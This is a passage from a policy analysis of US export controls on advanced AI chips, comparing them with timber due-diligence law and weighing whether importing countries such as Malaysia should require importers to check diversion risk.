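Some licence conditions cannot be checked from the papers for a single shipment. For example, the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register limits a product's total shipments to China and Macau to 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. If a company ships 100,000 chips to American customers, it may send at most 50,000 to China and Macau, but the papers for the 50,001st chip would look the same as those for the 50,000th. The Russian oak permit in the Lumber Liquidators case had the same weakness. In both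 cases, somebody has to keep a running total to know whether the limit has been exceeded.

### Legality that changes after delivery

Whether timber is legal depends mostly on how it was harvested. Preferred by Nature explains that the Timber Regulation does not cover the laws of countries through which the wood is later traded. The exporter can still break the harvest country's customs law, but how a Danish joiner uses a legal plank does not change whether it was legally harvested.

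A chip can become unlawful to use without leaving its rack. Under the Remote Access Rule, a data centre needs a licence if it starts to provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to a D:5 or Macau company, which is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

Suppose a very large data centre in Norway rents 700 H100s to a Chinese firm. Their aggregate TPP of 700 × 15,832, or about 11.1 million, is below the threshold. If the firm rents another 100, the total rises to 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence, although no chip has moved. The example assumes a large data centre because BIS also claims, on a disputed reading of its 2023 rule, that chips whose main remote user is Chinese need a licence. The operator would also need a licence if a Chinese group bought a Norwegian tenant that was renting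 800 chips, even without changing anything about its own business.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), whoever changes the use, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must apply for the licence. Data centres that already provided this much computing to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence if they want to continue. An exporter that ships without a licence must warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one. A copy of that warning proves that the operator knew about the rule, but not that it complied.

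The law can also change while a chip is in transit. A&O Shearman notes that shipments already on their way when BIS published the rule could continue under the old terms only if they arrived within 30 days. Reading the regulations was not always enough to learn which rules BIS enforced. In August 2026 the copy on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations, still contained instructions for the AI Diffusion Rule's country quotas, more than a year after BIS had said it would not enforce that rule. A file on a chip's legality therefore needs the date of every sale and change of use, and a record of the law on each date.

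### When a missing licence proves nothing

Many lawful exports need no licence. A company can send an H100 to a German buyer without one if the buyer is not a D:5 or Macau company and the exporter does not know of a prohibited end use. Exports to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require a licence unless the recipient is American or has an American ultimate parent. For these exempt exports, the exporter must send BIS a monthly report naming the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity.

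Neither the German importer's file nor that of a smuggler who should have applied for a licence would contain one. To tell them apart, an inspector needs the exporter's reasoning: the chip's classification, the destination, the parties' parent companies, the intended use and the date. Similarly, under the draft EU guidance, importers of farm goods and timber should be able to explain why some documents are present and others absent. A chip law could require the explanation in writing so that an official could check each step. However, the firm providing it would still benefit from concluding that no licence was needed.

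Whether an export is legal can depend on what the exporter knew. The licence requirement for data centres serving D:5 or Macau companies applies to exports only if the exporter has "knowledge" of that end use, which in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. If two companies sent identical servers to the same data centre in Norway without a licence, only the one that knew about the Chinese tenant would break the law. An inspector could not tell the legal shipment from the illegal one by examining the servers. Stolen timber, by contrast, is still illegally harvested even if the importer could not have known.

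### Could an importing country enforce foreign export law?

American export officers cannot seize a server in Kuala Lumpur on their own authority. A Malaysian law modelled on the Lacey Act could make it an offence to import, sell or rent a chip exported or transferred in breach of another country's export law. Malaysian police could then act on those breaches, and the legislature would not have to write its own list of controlled chips. Without such a law, investigators have to find a breach of existing local law. Malaysian officials tried to do this in 2025 when they examined server shipments linked to a fraud case in Singapore, according to Profit by Pakistan Today.

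The Lacey Act is a close precedent, since it covers breaches of foreign limits on exporting plants as well as illegal logging. But it also shows how difficult it is to enforce another country's export rules. In 2011 federal agents seized Indian ebony and rosewood from the guitar maker Gibson, believing that Indian law prohibited the export of such lightly processed wood. When the government settled the case in 2012, it accepted that the Indian rules were unclear and agreed not to act against future imports of these guitar parts until India clarified the rules. A Malaysian prosecutor would face similar arguments about the EAR, which BIS amends often. In data-centre cases, the prosecutor might have to prove what both the American exporter and the Malaysian importer knew.

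#### Sovereignty

When the EU requires compliance with Peruvian forest law, it supports Peru's authority over trees in Peru. American chip law, however, also applies to deals outside the United States. If Malaysia adopted all of it, a Malaysian company could commit an offence at home by selling a server to its neighbour without permission from Washington. Malaysian criminal law would also change whenever BIS published a new rule.

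Malaysia could limit the offence to chips that left the exporting country illegally, and use its own law for later sales. This narrow offence would be easier to defend but would miss much of the diversion. Until November 2026, most Malaysian buyers could receive an H100 without a licence. The breach came later, when somebody sent the chip on to China, and only Chinese law could make that import an offence. The narrow offence is more useful now that Malaysia is a licensed destination, because it would cover a server imported by a company that falsely claimed to have an American parent.

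A treaty would answer the sovereignty objection more directly. The European Union's timber agreement with Indonesia reaffirms sovereignty and equality, and such agreements list the laws that determine whether timber is legal. The United States and Malaysia could likewise agree on which chip rules Malaysian courts would enforce. However, the timber negotiations were very slow.

The United States has instead chosen to pressure countries that tolerate evasion. In the Remote Access Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens them with import restrictions and new licence requirements, among other measures. Some evidence suggests that pressure can work. Hoffmeister (2022), in *The European Regulatory Approach on Supply Chain Responsibility*, reports that the EU identified more than 50 countries as uncooperative on illegal fishing within a decade but banned fish imports from only six. He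 infers that most of the others improved their controls after talks with the EU, though better controls on paper may not reduce illegal fishing.

#### Trade law and blocking statutes

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict import bans and discrimination between members' goods. Hoffmeister, chief legal officer of the EU's diplomatic service, argues in a personal capacity that the EU's Timber Regulation complies because it applies equally to European wood. A chip law could copy this by covering breaches of any country's export law, but a country such as Malaysia would then have to enforce Chinese export controls as well as American ones.

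A law that enforced only American controls would be harder to justify. WTO rules let a member protect its own essential security interests, but Malaysia would mainly be protecting American ones. American chip controls also lack the UN Security Council resolutions and WTO waiver that supported controls on conflict diamonds. The timber precedent is therefore weaker than it looks, though Malaysia wouldn't necessarily lose a case.

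Blocking statutes forbid firms to obey certain foreign laws. The EU's statute, from 1996, lists American measures on Cuba and Iran but not the chip controls. China's rules of January 2021 allow its Commerce Ministry to prohibit compliance with foreign laws that unjustifiably stop Chinese firms from trading with companies in third countries. A Chinese firm that suffers a loss can then sue a company that complied with the foreign law. If the ministry issued such an order against the chip controls, a cloud company operating in Malaysia and China could be prosecuted in Malaysia for serving a Chinese customer and sued in China for refusing.

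### One server, three transactions

Suppose that in December 2026 an American company ships a server with eight H100s to a data-centre operator listed on the Malaysian stock exchange. The BIS licence names the operator and forbids resale without BIS's approval. The operator later sells the server, without asking BIS, to a private Malaysian company owned by a holding company in the British Virgin Islands. The private company installs the server alongside several thousand other chips, then rents 800 chips, including these eight, to a company registered in Singapore.

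An inspector receives the specifications, licence, customs entry, any Malaysian permit, delivery record, end-use statement, registry extracts, resale invoice and rental contract. Assuming all of them are genuine, they support these answers:

| Category | Sale | Resale | Rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Met | Met | Met |
| First export | Met | Met | Met |
| Later reexport or transfer | Not needed | Unmet | Unknowable |
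| Parties and ultimate parents | Met | Unknowable | Unknowable |
| End use | Unknowable | Unknowable | Unknowable |
| Import and customs law | Met | Not needed | Not needed |
| Licence conditions | Met | Unmet | Unmet |

The resale is unlawful because transfers within Malaysia now need a licence and because the original licence prohibited resale. If the private company had belonged to an American group, the general rule for Malaysia would have required only a monthly report, but the resale would still have breached the original licence. The inspector knows about the breach because the file includes the resale invoice. Without it, the remaining sale papers would show a licensed server at its original address.

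This server's papers alone aren't enough to judge whether the rental is legal. The server's eight chips have an aggregate TPP of 126,656, about 1% of the threshold, but all 800 chips together exceed it. If the tenant's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, the owner needs a licence unless the recommender exemption applies. If the tenant is Singaporean and works only for itself, the rule doesn't require a licence. If a Singaporean tenant trains models for a Chinese company, the owner may need one, because the rule also covers indirect access.

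The next time the private company ordered servers, the exporter would have to ask about its customers, and the tenant's silence could leave the company unable to answer. Lawyers disagree about what would follow. Holland & Knight reads the rule as presuming that the exporter knows of the prohibited use, whereas National Law Review and A&O Shearman see only a red flag, a warning sign that the exporter can still resolve.

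## Choosing who must do the checking

In the Malaysian example, TSMC, the American exporter, the listed operator and the private company that bought the server each held the chips or a contract for them at some point. A legislature could make any of these firms responsible for checking. The choice depends on how many firms the authorities would have to supervise, what those firms can see, how much they earn by not checking, and whether a court can punish them.

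| Who checks | Number of firms | What they can see | What they gain by not looking | Whose courts reach them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry or packager | A few advanced foundries, a few dozen packagers | Manufacturing process, chip size, the designer's identity | A large order | Mostly Taiwan, South Korea and the US |
| Exporter | Chip designers, server makers and many resellers | Buyer, price, delivery address, stated use | A sale | US courts if it is American; foreign resellers are harder to reach |
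| Importer | Unknown, even to Malaysia's government | The goods, the customs entry, the next buyer | A resale margin, or the whole profit from diversion | Courts of the importing country |
| Data-centre operator | 55 data centres running in Malaysia alone | The racks, and sometimes the tenants | Rent | Courts of the host country |

The United States relies mainly on exporters to do the checking and has added a special duty for foundries. Importers have the lightest duties. The United States reaches foreign data centres partly through the exporters that supply them.

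### What an exporter has to know

Many American export offences depend on the exporter's "knowledge". Under the EAR, a company knows a fact if it is certain or nearly certain of it, or is aware of a high probability that it is true. BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that the company consciously disregarded facts it had or wilfully avoided learning more. For example, a sales manager who has seen a delivery schedule for Shenzhen cannot rely on an end-use statement that names Kuala Lumpur.

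In its guidance, BIS tells exporters not to "self-blind". For example, a firm may not instruct its sales staff to stop customers from mentioning where the goods will end up. BIS usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor when it sets a penalty.

Under the same guidance, however, an exporter that sees no red flag may generally accept what the customer tells it. A European timber importer has to collect information on every product, whether or not it suspects a problem. American law punishes a firm for avoiding information but often doesn't require it to seek any. The Remote Access Rule brings American law closer to the timber model for data centres. Holland & Knight describe an "affirmative obligation" on exporters to obtain information about a data centre's checks on its customers.

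If a destination requires a licence, BIS can also impose a civil penalty on an exporter that ships without one, even if the exporter made an honest mistake. The maximum is the greater of $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. BIS can also ban a company from dealing in American goods. A criminal conviction requires proof that the violation was wilful, and can bring a fine of $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

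In 2023 the American hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than 7.4 million drives without a licence. It had interpreted a rule on foreign-made goods more narrowly than BIS did, and kept selling after its main competitors had stopped. In 2025 Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Employees of its Chinese subsidiary knew that the customer's name was an alias for the university and hid this from the company's compliance staff, but Cadence was still liable. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed to pay about $252 million over machines that reached the Chinese chipmaker SMIC through South Korea. The penalty was the legal maximum, about twice the value of the shipments.

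None of these cases involved AI chips, whose high profit margins make deterrence harder. Suppose a reseller makes $10 million on a $100 million sale. A $200 million fine outweighs that profit if the chance of paying it is above 5%. For a chip designer that makes $70 million on the same sale, the chance would have to be above 35%. Prison sentences and export bans also deter, but a company with Nvidia's margins still has more reason than a hard-drive maker to avoid investigating a doubtful buyer.

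### The licence requirement for five countries

Until November 2026, the case against a company that shipped H100s to a Malaysian buyer usually depended on what the company knew about where the chips would go next. Under the Remote Access Rule, shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence because of their destination. Sending a server to Kuala Lumpur without a required licence breaks the rule even if the exporter believed the end-use statement, so BIS does not have to prove the exporter's state of mind.

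BIS decides applications case by case. According to National Law Review, it considers American national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. An honest Malaysian buyer can therefore be turned down because of its government's record. By contrast, BIS presumes approval for a separate group of countries that it lists over national-security or missile-technology concerns, according to A&O Shearman. The US Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five.

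Shipments to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Each report must list the parties, the quantities, the product's stock number, the transaction date and any further end users, and is due on the first business day of the following month. An exporter that ships a server on 1 December 2026 therefore has until 4 January 2027 to report it, by which time a smuggler could have moved it to another country. The report helps investigators find a diverted server but comes too late for them to stop the first shipment.

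It is sensible to treat the subsidiaries of American companies as safer, because American courts can reach the parent company. But a parent company does not always control its staff, and in the alleged Supermicro scheme the seller was American. The exemption also affects who builds data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect demand to shift towards American customers and operators without links to China.

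The rule may still change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies to consider raising their concerns.

### Customer checks and testing for sales to China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China itself of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100's, and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The newer B200 does not qualify because its TPP is about 36,000.

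The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, an exporter would have to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China. BIS still refuses licences by default for shipments directly from Taiwan or to Chinese companies in other countries.

To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter has to make several certifications with its application. Apart from the 50% cap on sales, the main ones concern the following:

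- **American supply.** Exports must not delay orders from customers in the United States or use foundry capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- **Prohibited users.** The chips must not be for military or weapons use, and no military or blacklisted party may have remote access.
- **Customer checks.** The exporter obtains a description of the recipient's KYC procedures and gives it to BIS.
- **Remote users.** The exporter lists any planned cloud customers in, or with headquarters or an ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.
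- **Trained models.** A recipient that rents out the chips may not pass model weights trained on them to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training.
- **Physical security.** The exporter describes how the recipient will guard the chips.

An independent laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial stake in any party to the deal. It chooses a representative sample of the chips and measures their processing performance, memory bandwidth and other specifications. The exporter sends the resulting certificate to BIS.

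A laboratory's findings are better evidence than the exporter's own description, because the laboratory can discover that a crate contains a faster chip than the licence allows. However, the exporter chooses and pays the laboratory, so the laboratory has a reason to keep its client happy, as European timber monitoring organisations do. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason.

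The test cannot show who will use the chips after they arrive. For that, BIS relies mostly on information the exporter obtained from the Chinese recipient. BIS promises to confirm the certifications routinely, but a recipient that intended to break the rules could describe excellent KYC procedures and leave a customer off the list.

### Why BIS turned to the foundries

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a piece of silicon made by TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip. American rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the silicon, and told the American authorities. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but the US government put Sophgo on a trade blacklist in January 2025. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion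 or more.

Huawei obtained between two and three million dies (individual pieces of silicon) through the foundry, according to estimates published in 2025. Each has perhaps a third of an H100's performance. If most of them ended up in working chips, they provided at least as much computing power as Epoch's median estimate for everything smuggled into China by the end of 2025. A single customer who deceives a foundry can therefore obtain more computing power than a large group of smugglers further down the supply chain.

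The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025, addresses the same weakness. Under the previous guidance, a foundry had to look more closely at a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. BIS (2025) found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order dies just below the transistor threshold and have another company package them together. Huawei combined two dies in a later chip, the Ascend 910C.

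A foundry may not know how fast the finished chip will be. Its contract can forbid it from analysing the customer's design file, and performance is hard to work out even with the file. BIS therefore based the rule on facts that the foundry and the packager can check themselves.

#### How the foundry classifies an order

The rule applies to logic chips, meaning processors and not memory, made with the "16/14 nanometre" process or a more advanced one. It also covers chips with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat. The foundry must presume that such a chip is a controlled data-centre chip. Under the rule as BIS wrote it in January 2025, there were three ways to overcome that presumption:

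1. **The designer is approved or authorised.** The US government has vetted approved designers, and the foundry can accept their statement of a chip's performance. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla. Authorised designers have had less scrutiny, so the foundry must report on them.
2. **The foundry packages the chip itself.** It must do so outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
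3. **An approved packager makes the same attestation.** BIS initially approved 24 packagers, including Amkor, ASE and TSMC itself.

If none of these applies, the foundry must treat the ordered chip as a controlled AI chip and comply with the licence requirements. BIS expected the rule to produce 375 more licence applications a year.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, to allow for ordinary processors becoming denser. Some already far exceed these limits, such as Apple's M3 Max laptop processor, with 92 billion transistors. Designers of such chips need the first route.

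The foundry estimates the number of transistors as follows:

transistors in a die ≈ transistors that the process can fit in a square millimetre × area of the die in square millimetres

The transistor estimate multiplies the density of the manufacturing process by the area of each die, then adds up the dies in the package. Suppose a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre and a die measures 250 square millimetres. The estimate is 25 billion, which is below the limit. If the packager puts two of these dies together, the total is 50 billion and the attestation route is no longer available. The foundry already knows the density and the area, so the designer cannot lower the estimate by lying about the chip. However, a foundry that does not do the packaging depends on the packager to report how many dies went in.

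#### Authorised designers

Until 13 April 2026, a designer could be authorised if it was headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, had no location or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and agreed to supply information for the foundry's reports. After that date it also had to apply for approval, and its authorised status would end 180 days after it applied. BIS thus gave allied firms time to go through government vetting.

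The foundry sends BIS a quarterly report with each authorised designer's name and address and the products and quantities it bought. The foundry also submits a vetting form with questions about whether the designer is a genuine business, whether any party is on a US restricted list and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. An unresolved "yes" on the form is a red flag that the foundry must investigate before it continues.

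BIS explained that few foundries can make these chips, so it is cheaper to collect information from the foundries than from all their customers. Audits of mineral smelters rely on the same reasoning, but a smelter mixes ore from many mines, whereas a foundry knows which designer ordered each wafer.

#### What changed in November 2026

The Remote Access Rule closed the second and third routes for designers located or ultimately owned in China, the other countries that BIS lists over national-security, missile or arms-embargo concerns, or the five countries that now need licences. A low transistor count is no longer enough for these designers. They generally need to be approved or authorised, and companies from arms-embargoed countries are not eligible for either status. A Chinese designer's order therefore needs a licence even if a trusted packager confirms that the chip is small.

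The new rule also closed a legal gap. The original foundry rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce. A separate provision now requires a licence for any destination when a foundry or packager ships a controlled data-centre chip for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised.

The rule affects some firms in friendly countries. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot become authorised because Israel is outside the eligible groups, so those without approval face immediate disruption. Morrison Foerster expect major effects on many industries from parts of the rule that companies did not anticipate.

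The foundry duty is the most promising American measure against companies that order chips under a false identity, but it has much less effect on the diversion of Nvidia's products. Nvidia is an approved designer, so TSMC can lawfully make an H100 for it, and TSMC would have no record of a reseller later sending that chip to China.

### What importing countries require

#### Malaysia

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Its July 2025 permit rule covers all exports, transhipments and transit of American high-performance AI chips, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025).

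The legal text appears narrower. Malaysia's trade ministry issued the directive under a provision on goods that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) concludes that, on a plain reading, exporters must notify the ministry only if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect such a use. They must do so at least 30 days in advance, and the ministry then decides whether they need a permit. A trader who sends H100s to a Chinese online shop could argue that the directive does not apply. The law firm leaves open whether the ministry will demand notice in every case.

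Unlike the announcement, the directive is not limited to American chips. It also incorporates American law more directly than its wording suggests. Its main chip category mirrors the American control list, and Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* reports that a permit application must include the manufacturer's classification and a reexport licence from the country of origin. A Malaysian official can therefore refuse a permit because an American document is missing, without proving that anyone broke American law.

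A company that knowingly breaks the notification rule faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit (about $4.8 million), roughly the price of sixteen servers with eight H100s each, at $300,000 a server. Unlike the American maximum, the Malaysian one does not rise with the value of the goods, so the fine is a weak deterrent to a large smuggling operation. Individuals can also go to prison for up to ten years.

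None of this gives the government a record of what arrives. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked the United States for a list of importers so that customs officers could monitor whether the equipment later left the country.

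BIS should soon hold much of that list. Since 19 November, exporters have had to name the recipient of a controlled chip bound for Malaysia, either in a licence application or, for exempt American companies, in a monthly report. But licensing information is generally confidential, so American officials would have to decide to share it. Singapore's authorities have already complained about this kind of problem, stating in November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in a 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies.

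Malaysia also plans to collect information itself. On 12 November Johari announced that data centres would have to disclose how much electricity they use and how many graphics processors (the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI) they import. He also wanted the names of the operators and large cloud companies behind each site, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The duty would cover only chips under American export controls. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the Digital Ministry expects to present a data-centre bill in 2027, if the government approves it.

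Electricity use can show that something is wrong. If an operator declares 10,000 accelerators but uses only enough power for an office, an inspector has good reason to visit. But according to The Vanguard USA, Tom's Hardware considers it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of accelerators from power use alone. Power use also depends on the chip model, the cooling and how busy the machines are. An operator that had sold a tenth of its chips could easily hide the difference.

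The larger difficulty is that the data centre may not be the importer. According to Johari, some parties rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. An operator that rents out space in this way supplies power, cooling and a locked room, and may know little about the equipment inside or who uses it. A disclosure law that covers only operators could miss the tenant who brought in the chips and is best placed to remove them.

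#### Singapore, Taiwan and the European Union

Singapore's strategic-goods law controls exports, transhipment, transit and brokering. Its foreign minister said in February 2025 that the country enforces multilateral export controls but has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral ones. That month, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Fraud law applies only if prosecutors can prove that somebody lied, and it would not cover an importer that asked its buyer nothing.

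Taiwan requires export permits for strategic high-tech goods and added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted parties in June 2025. As a result, Taiwanese prosecutors can use domestic law to charge a trader who falsifies a server's destination, and TSMC has a reason under that law to check its customers.

The European Union's main law on dual-use goods, Regulation 2021/821, covers exports, brokering, transit and technical assistance. It does not require a company that imports an accelerator to investigate the sale, although the EU does impose such a duty on companies that import timber. Companies can also move most listed goods between member states without a licence, so a chip that enters through one country can leave through another with weaker controls.

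### The case for a duty on the first placer

Lawmakers can build a due-diligence duty for chips, like the one for timber, from existing laws. Before customs releases a server, the importer would file a statement giving its maker and model, the American licence or the reason none was needed, the buyer and its ultimate parent, and the address where the server will run. The importer would have to assess the risk of diversion and refuse to sell if it could not make that risk negligible. These steps come from the EU's timber laws. Malaysia already asks for the American licence when a chip leaves the country, and the monthly reports to BIS contain most of the other information.

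Such a law would give Malaysia the list that Johari is requesting from Washington. It would also make prosecution easier, because officials could demand a company's statement and act on a false or careless one without first proving that a chip had reached China. Asked in November about Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Johari said that if a company buys chips for its own data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use", according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports him saying that he had seen no documents showing that tenants had traded the chips. If the law required companies to keep such documents, failing to have them would at least be an offence.

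The importer is also the first party in the chain that local courts can reach easily. A California court may hold an American exporter to account, but it has little power over a reseller in Kuala Lumpur unless the reseller travels to the United States or holds assets there.

### The case against it

A timber importer checks a harvest that has already happened. With chips, the breach usually comes after import, so the first placer would have to predict what its customers will do. A prediction is harder to check than a past event, and a wrong one is easier to excuse. The first placer's papers could all be accurate on the day of import, and an inspector still couldn't learn from them what happened the following month.

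The importer may also be the smuggler, in which case the law would require the offender to assess the risk of its own offence. A furniture retailer that imports illegal oak usually wants to keep trading, so fines and bad publicity matter to it. But a smuggler can set up a company, import servers worth $50 million, file a careful statement, sell the servers and close the company. An honest exporter is a better check on such a company because it wants to keep its licence to trade and can refuse to ship.

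A first-placer law applies when goods enter a country's market, so the duty would not cover some diverted chips. A crate moved between planes in Kuala Lumpur or held in a free-trade zone may never enter the market. Malaysia's permit rule covers transhipment and transit, so it would still be needed for these shipments.

A government might instead license each import. Advanced AI servers are few and expensive compared with timber consignments, so an official could decide on each large shipment before it arrived. Careless answers are less likely to get through licensing than through self-assessment, but licensing requires trained staff and makes the government share responsibility for mistakes.

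These objections weaken the case for copying the timber law unchanged, but they don't rule out a duty at import. The importer could remain answerable for each chip until it reports a sale to another registered owner, who would then take over the duty. A new company could be required to post a bond, which it would lose if the chips disappeared. The operator of the building could be required to confirm in writing that the servers had arrived, so a smuggler would need a second firm to lie. With these additions, the duty would mainly keep track of who is responsible for each chip, which is more realistic than expecting importers to judge their customers well. The exporter would still have to make the more thorough check before shipment.

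#### Why an importing country would bother

Importing countries have economic reasons not to check closely. Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all approved investment, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. By industry estimates, about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. A strict Malaysian law could send those customers to a neighbouring country with a weaker one, just as teak traders allegedly moved to more lenient ports in Europe.

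To discourage leniency, the US Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion of the Remote Access Rule with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export-control system. It could also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on its blacklist, the Entity List, or temporarily prohibit exports to them. Import restrictions could hurt industries that have nothing to do with computing, which gives a government a reason to act against evasion even if its data-centre companies object.

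The pressure has already had some effect. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, promised on 25 November that "we will comply", and the government pledged to tell data centres not to host or serve companies that the US government had blacklisted. Operators can act on a list of names much sooner than Parliament can pass a law, but a smuggler can register a company under a new name within days.

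## Checking a chip shipment, step by step

A server seller checks a shipment in nine steps. The seller identifies the parties, classifies the goods, collects papers, confirms them with whoever issued them, assesses the risk, resolves any red flags, writes the contract, checks again after delivery and keeps the records. An importer that resells servers can take the same steps with its own customers. The EAR requires some of these steps, and BIS recommends others.

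### BIS's red flags for AI chips

BIS's main advice on the subject is its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published on 13 May 2025. It lists eleven red flags, seven checks to make on new customers and cloud providers, and information to request. It adds to BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the general "know your customer" guidance for exporters. A company can choose other safeguards, but Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* notes that many of the smuggling schemes alleged by prosecutors involved these red flags, so officials increasingly expect companies to notice them.

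Some red flags are facts a seller can look up or check in person. Others depend on what the buyer or its data centre is willing to state, so a dishonest buyer can avoid them by signing a false statement. The table combines a few red flags that overlap.

| Red flag | Fact or statement | How to check without relying on the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced chips received before October 2022, or a large increase since | Fact | Seller's own sales records; trade data where available |
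| Home address, for more chips than a person could use | Fact | Maps, property records, a visit |
| Little or no online presence, or suspicious differences between the English and other versions of a website | Fact, but cheap to fake | Read every version; look up when someone registered the site |
| Unknown installation address, headquarters or ultimate parent | Missing statement | Company registries; the data centre |
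| Freight forwarder, mail centre or similar firm named as final recipient | Fact | Look up the firm's business |
| Address the same as, or close to, that of a party on a US restricted list | Fact | Search the lists by address as well as name |
| End user based at a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Fact | A visit |
| Purchaser in a country that already needs a licence | Fact | Compare the address with the country lists |
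| Data centre does not or cannot affirm that it has enough power, cooling and space | Statement | Electricity contract, a visit |
| Cloud provider does not or cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China | Statement | Customer records |

A data centre's power supply can be checked in person, but BIS's red flag appears only if the data centre fails to affirm that it has one. BIS therefore recommends that suppliers visit the site or hire independent auditors. It advises extra scrutiny of data centres that can run 10 megawatts or more of AI servers, because they could train models for Chinese companies. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 10 megawatts would power about 1,000 such servers. A smuggler can use a much smaller site as cover, because all they need is a believable delivery address.

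BIS also suggests checking whether a new customer was formed after October 2022, when the controls began. In one American case, the accused had formed their company 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips. But many honest AI companies are young too, and a smuggler can buy an old company that has never traded. The flag for purchase history is even broader, since it covers almost any company that has joined the AI boom. Both flags are better reasons to investigate a buyer than to refuse one.

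#### Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies

On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply a D:5 or Macau company wherever it is located. For example, they need one to supply the Malaysian subsidiary of a Shenzhen firm. The requirement dates from November 2023. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved it to another part of the EAR, and when BIS stopped enforcing most of that rule, some exporters wondered whether the requirement had lapsed. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance covers servers containing the chips as well as the chips themselves.

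Nobody knows how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought during the confusion. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese owned subsidiaries located outside China* reported a claim of hundreds of thousands, which would be comparable to Epoch's estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* said the number was unclear. BIS let bona fide data centres keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

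### The nine steps

#### 1. Identify every party and its ultimate parent

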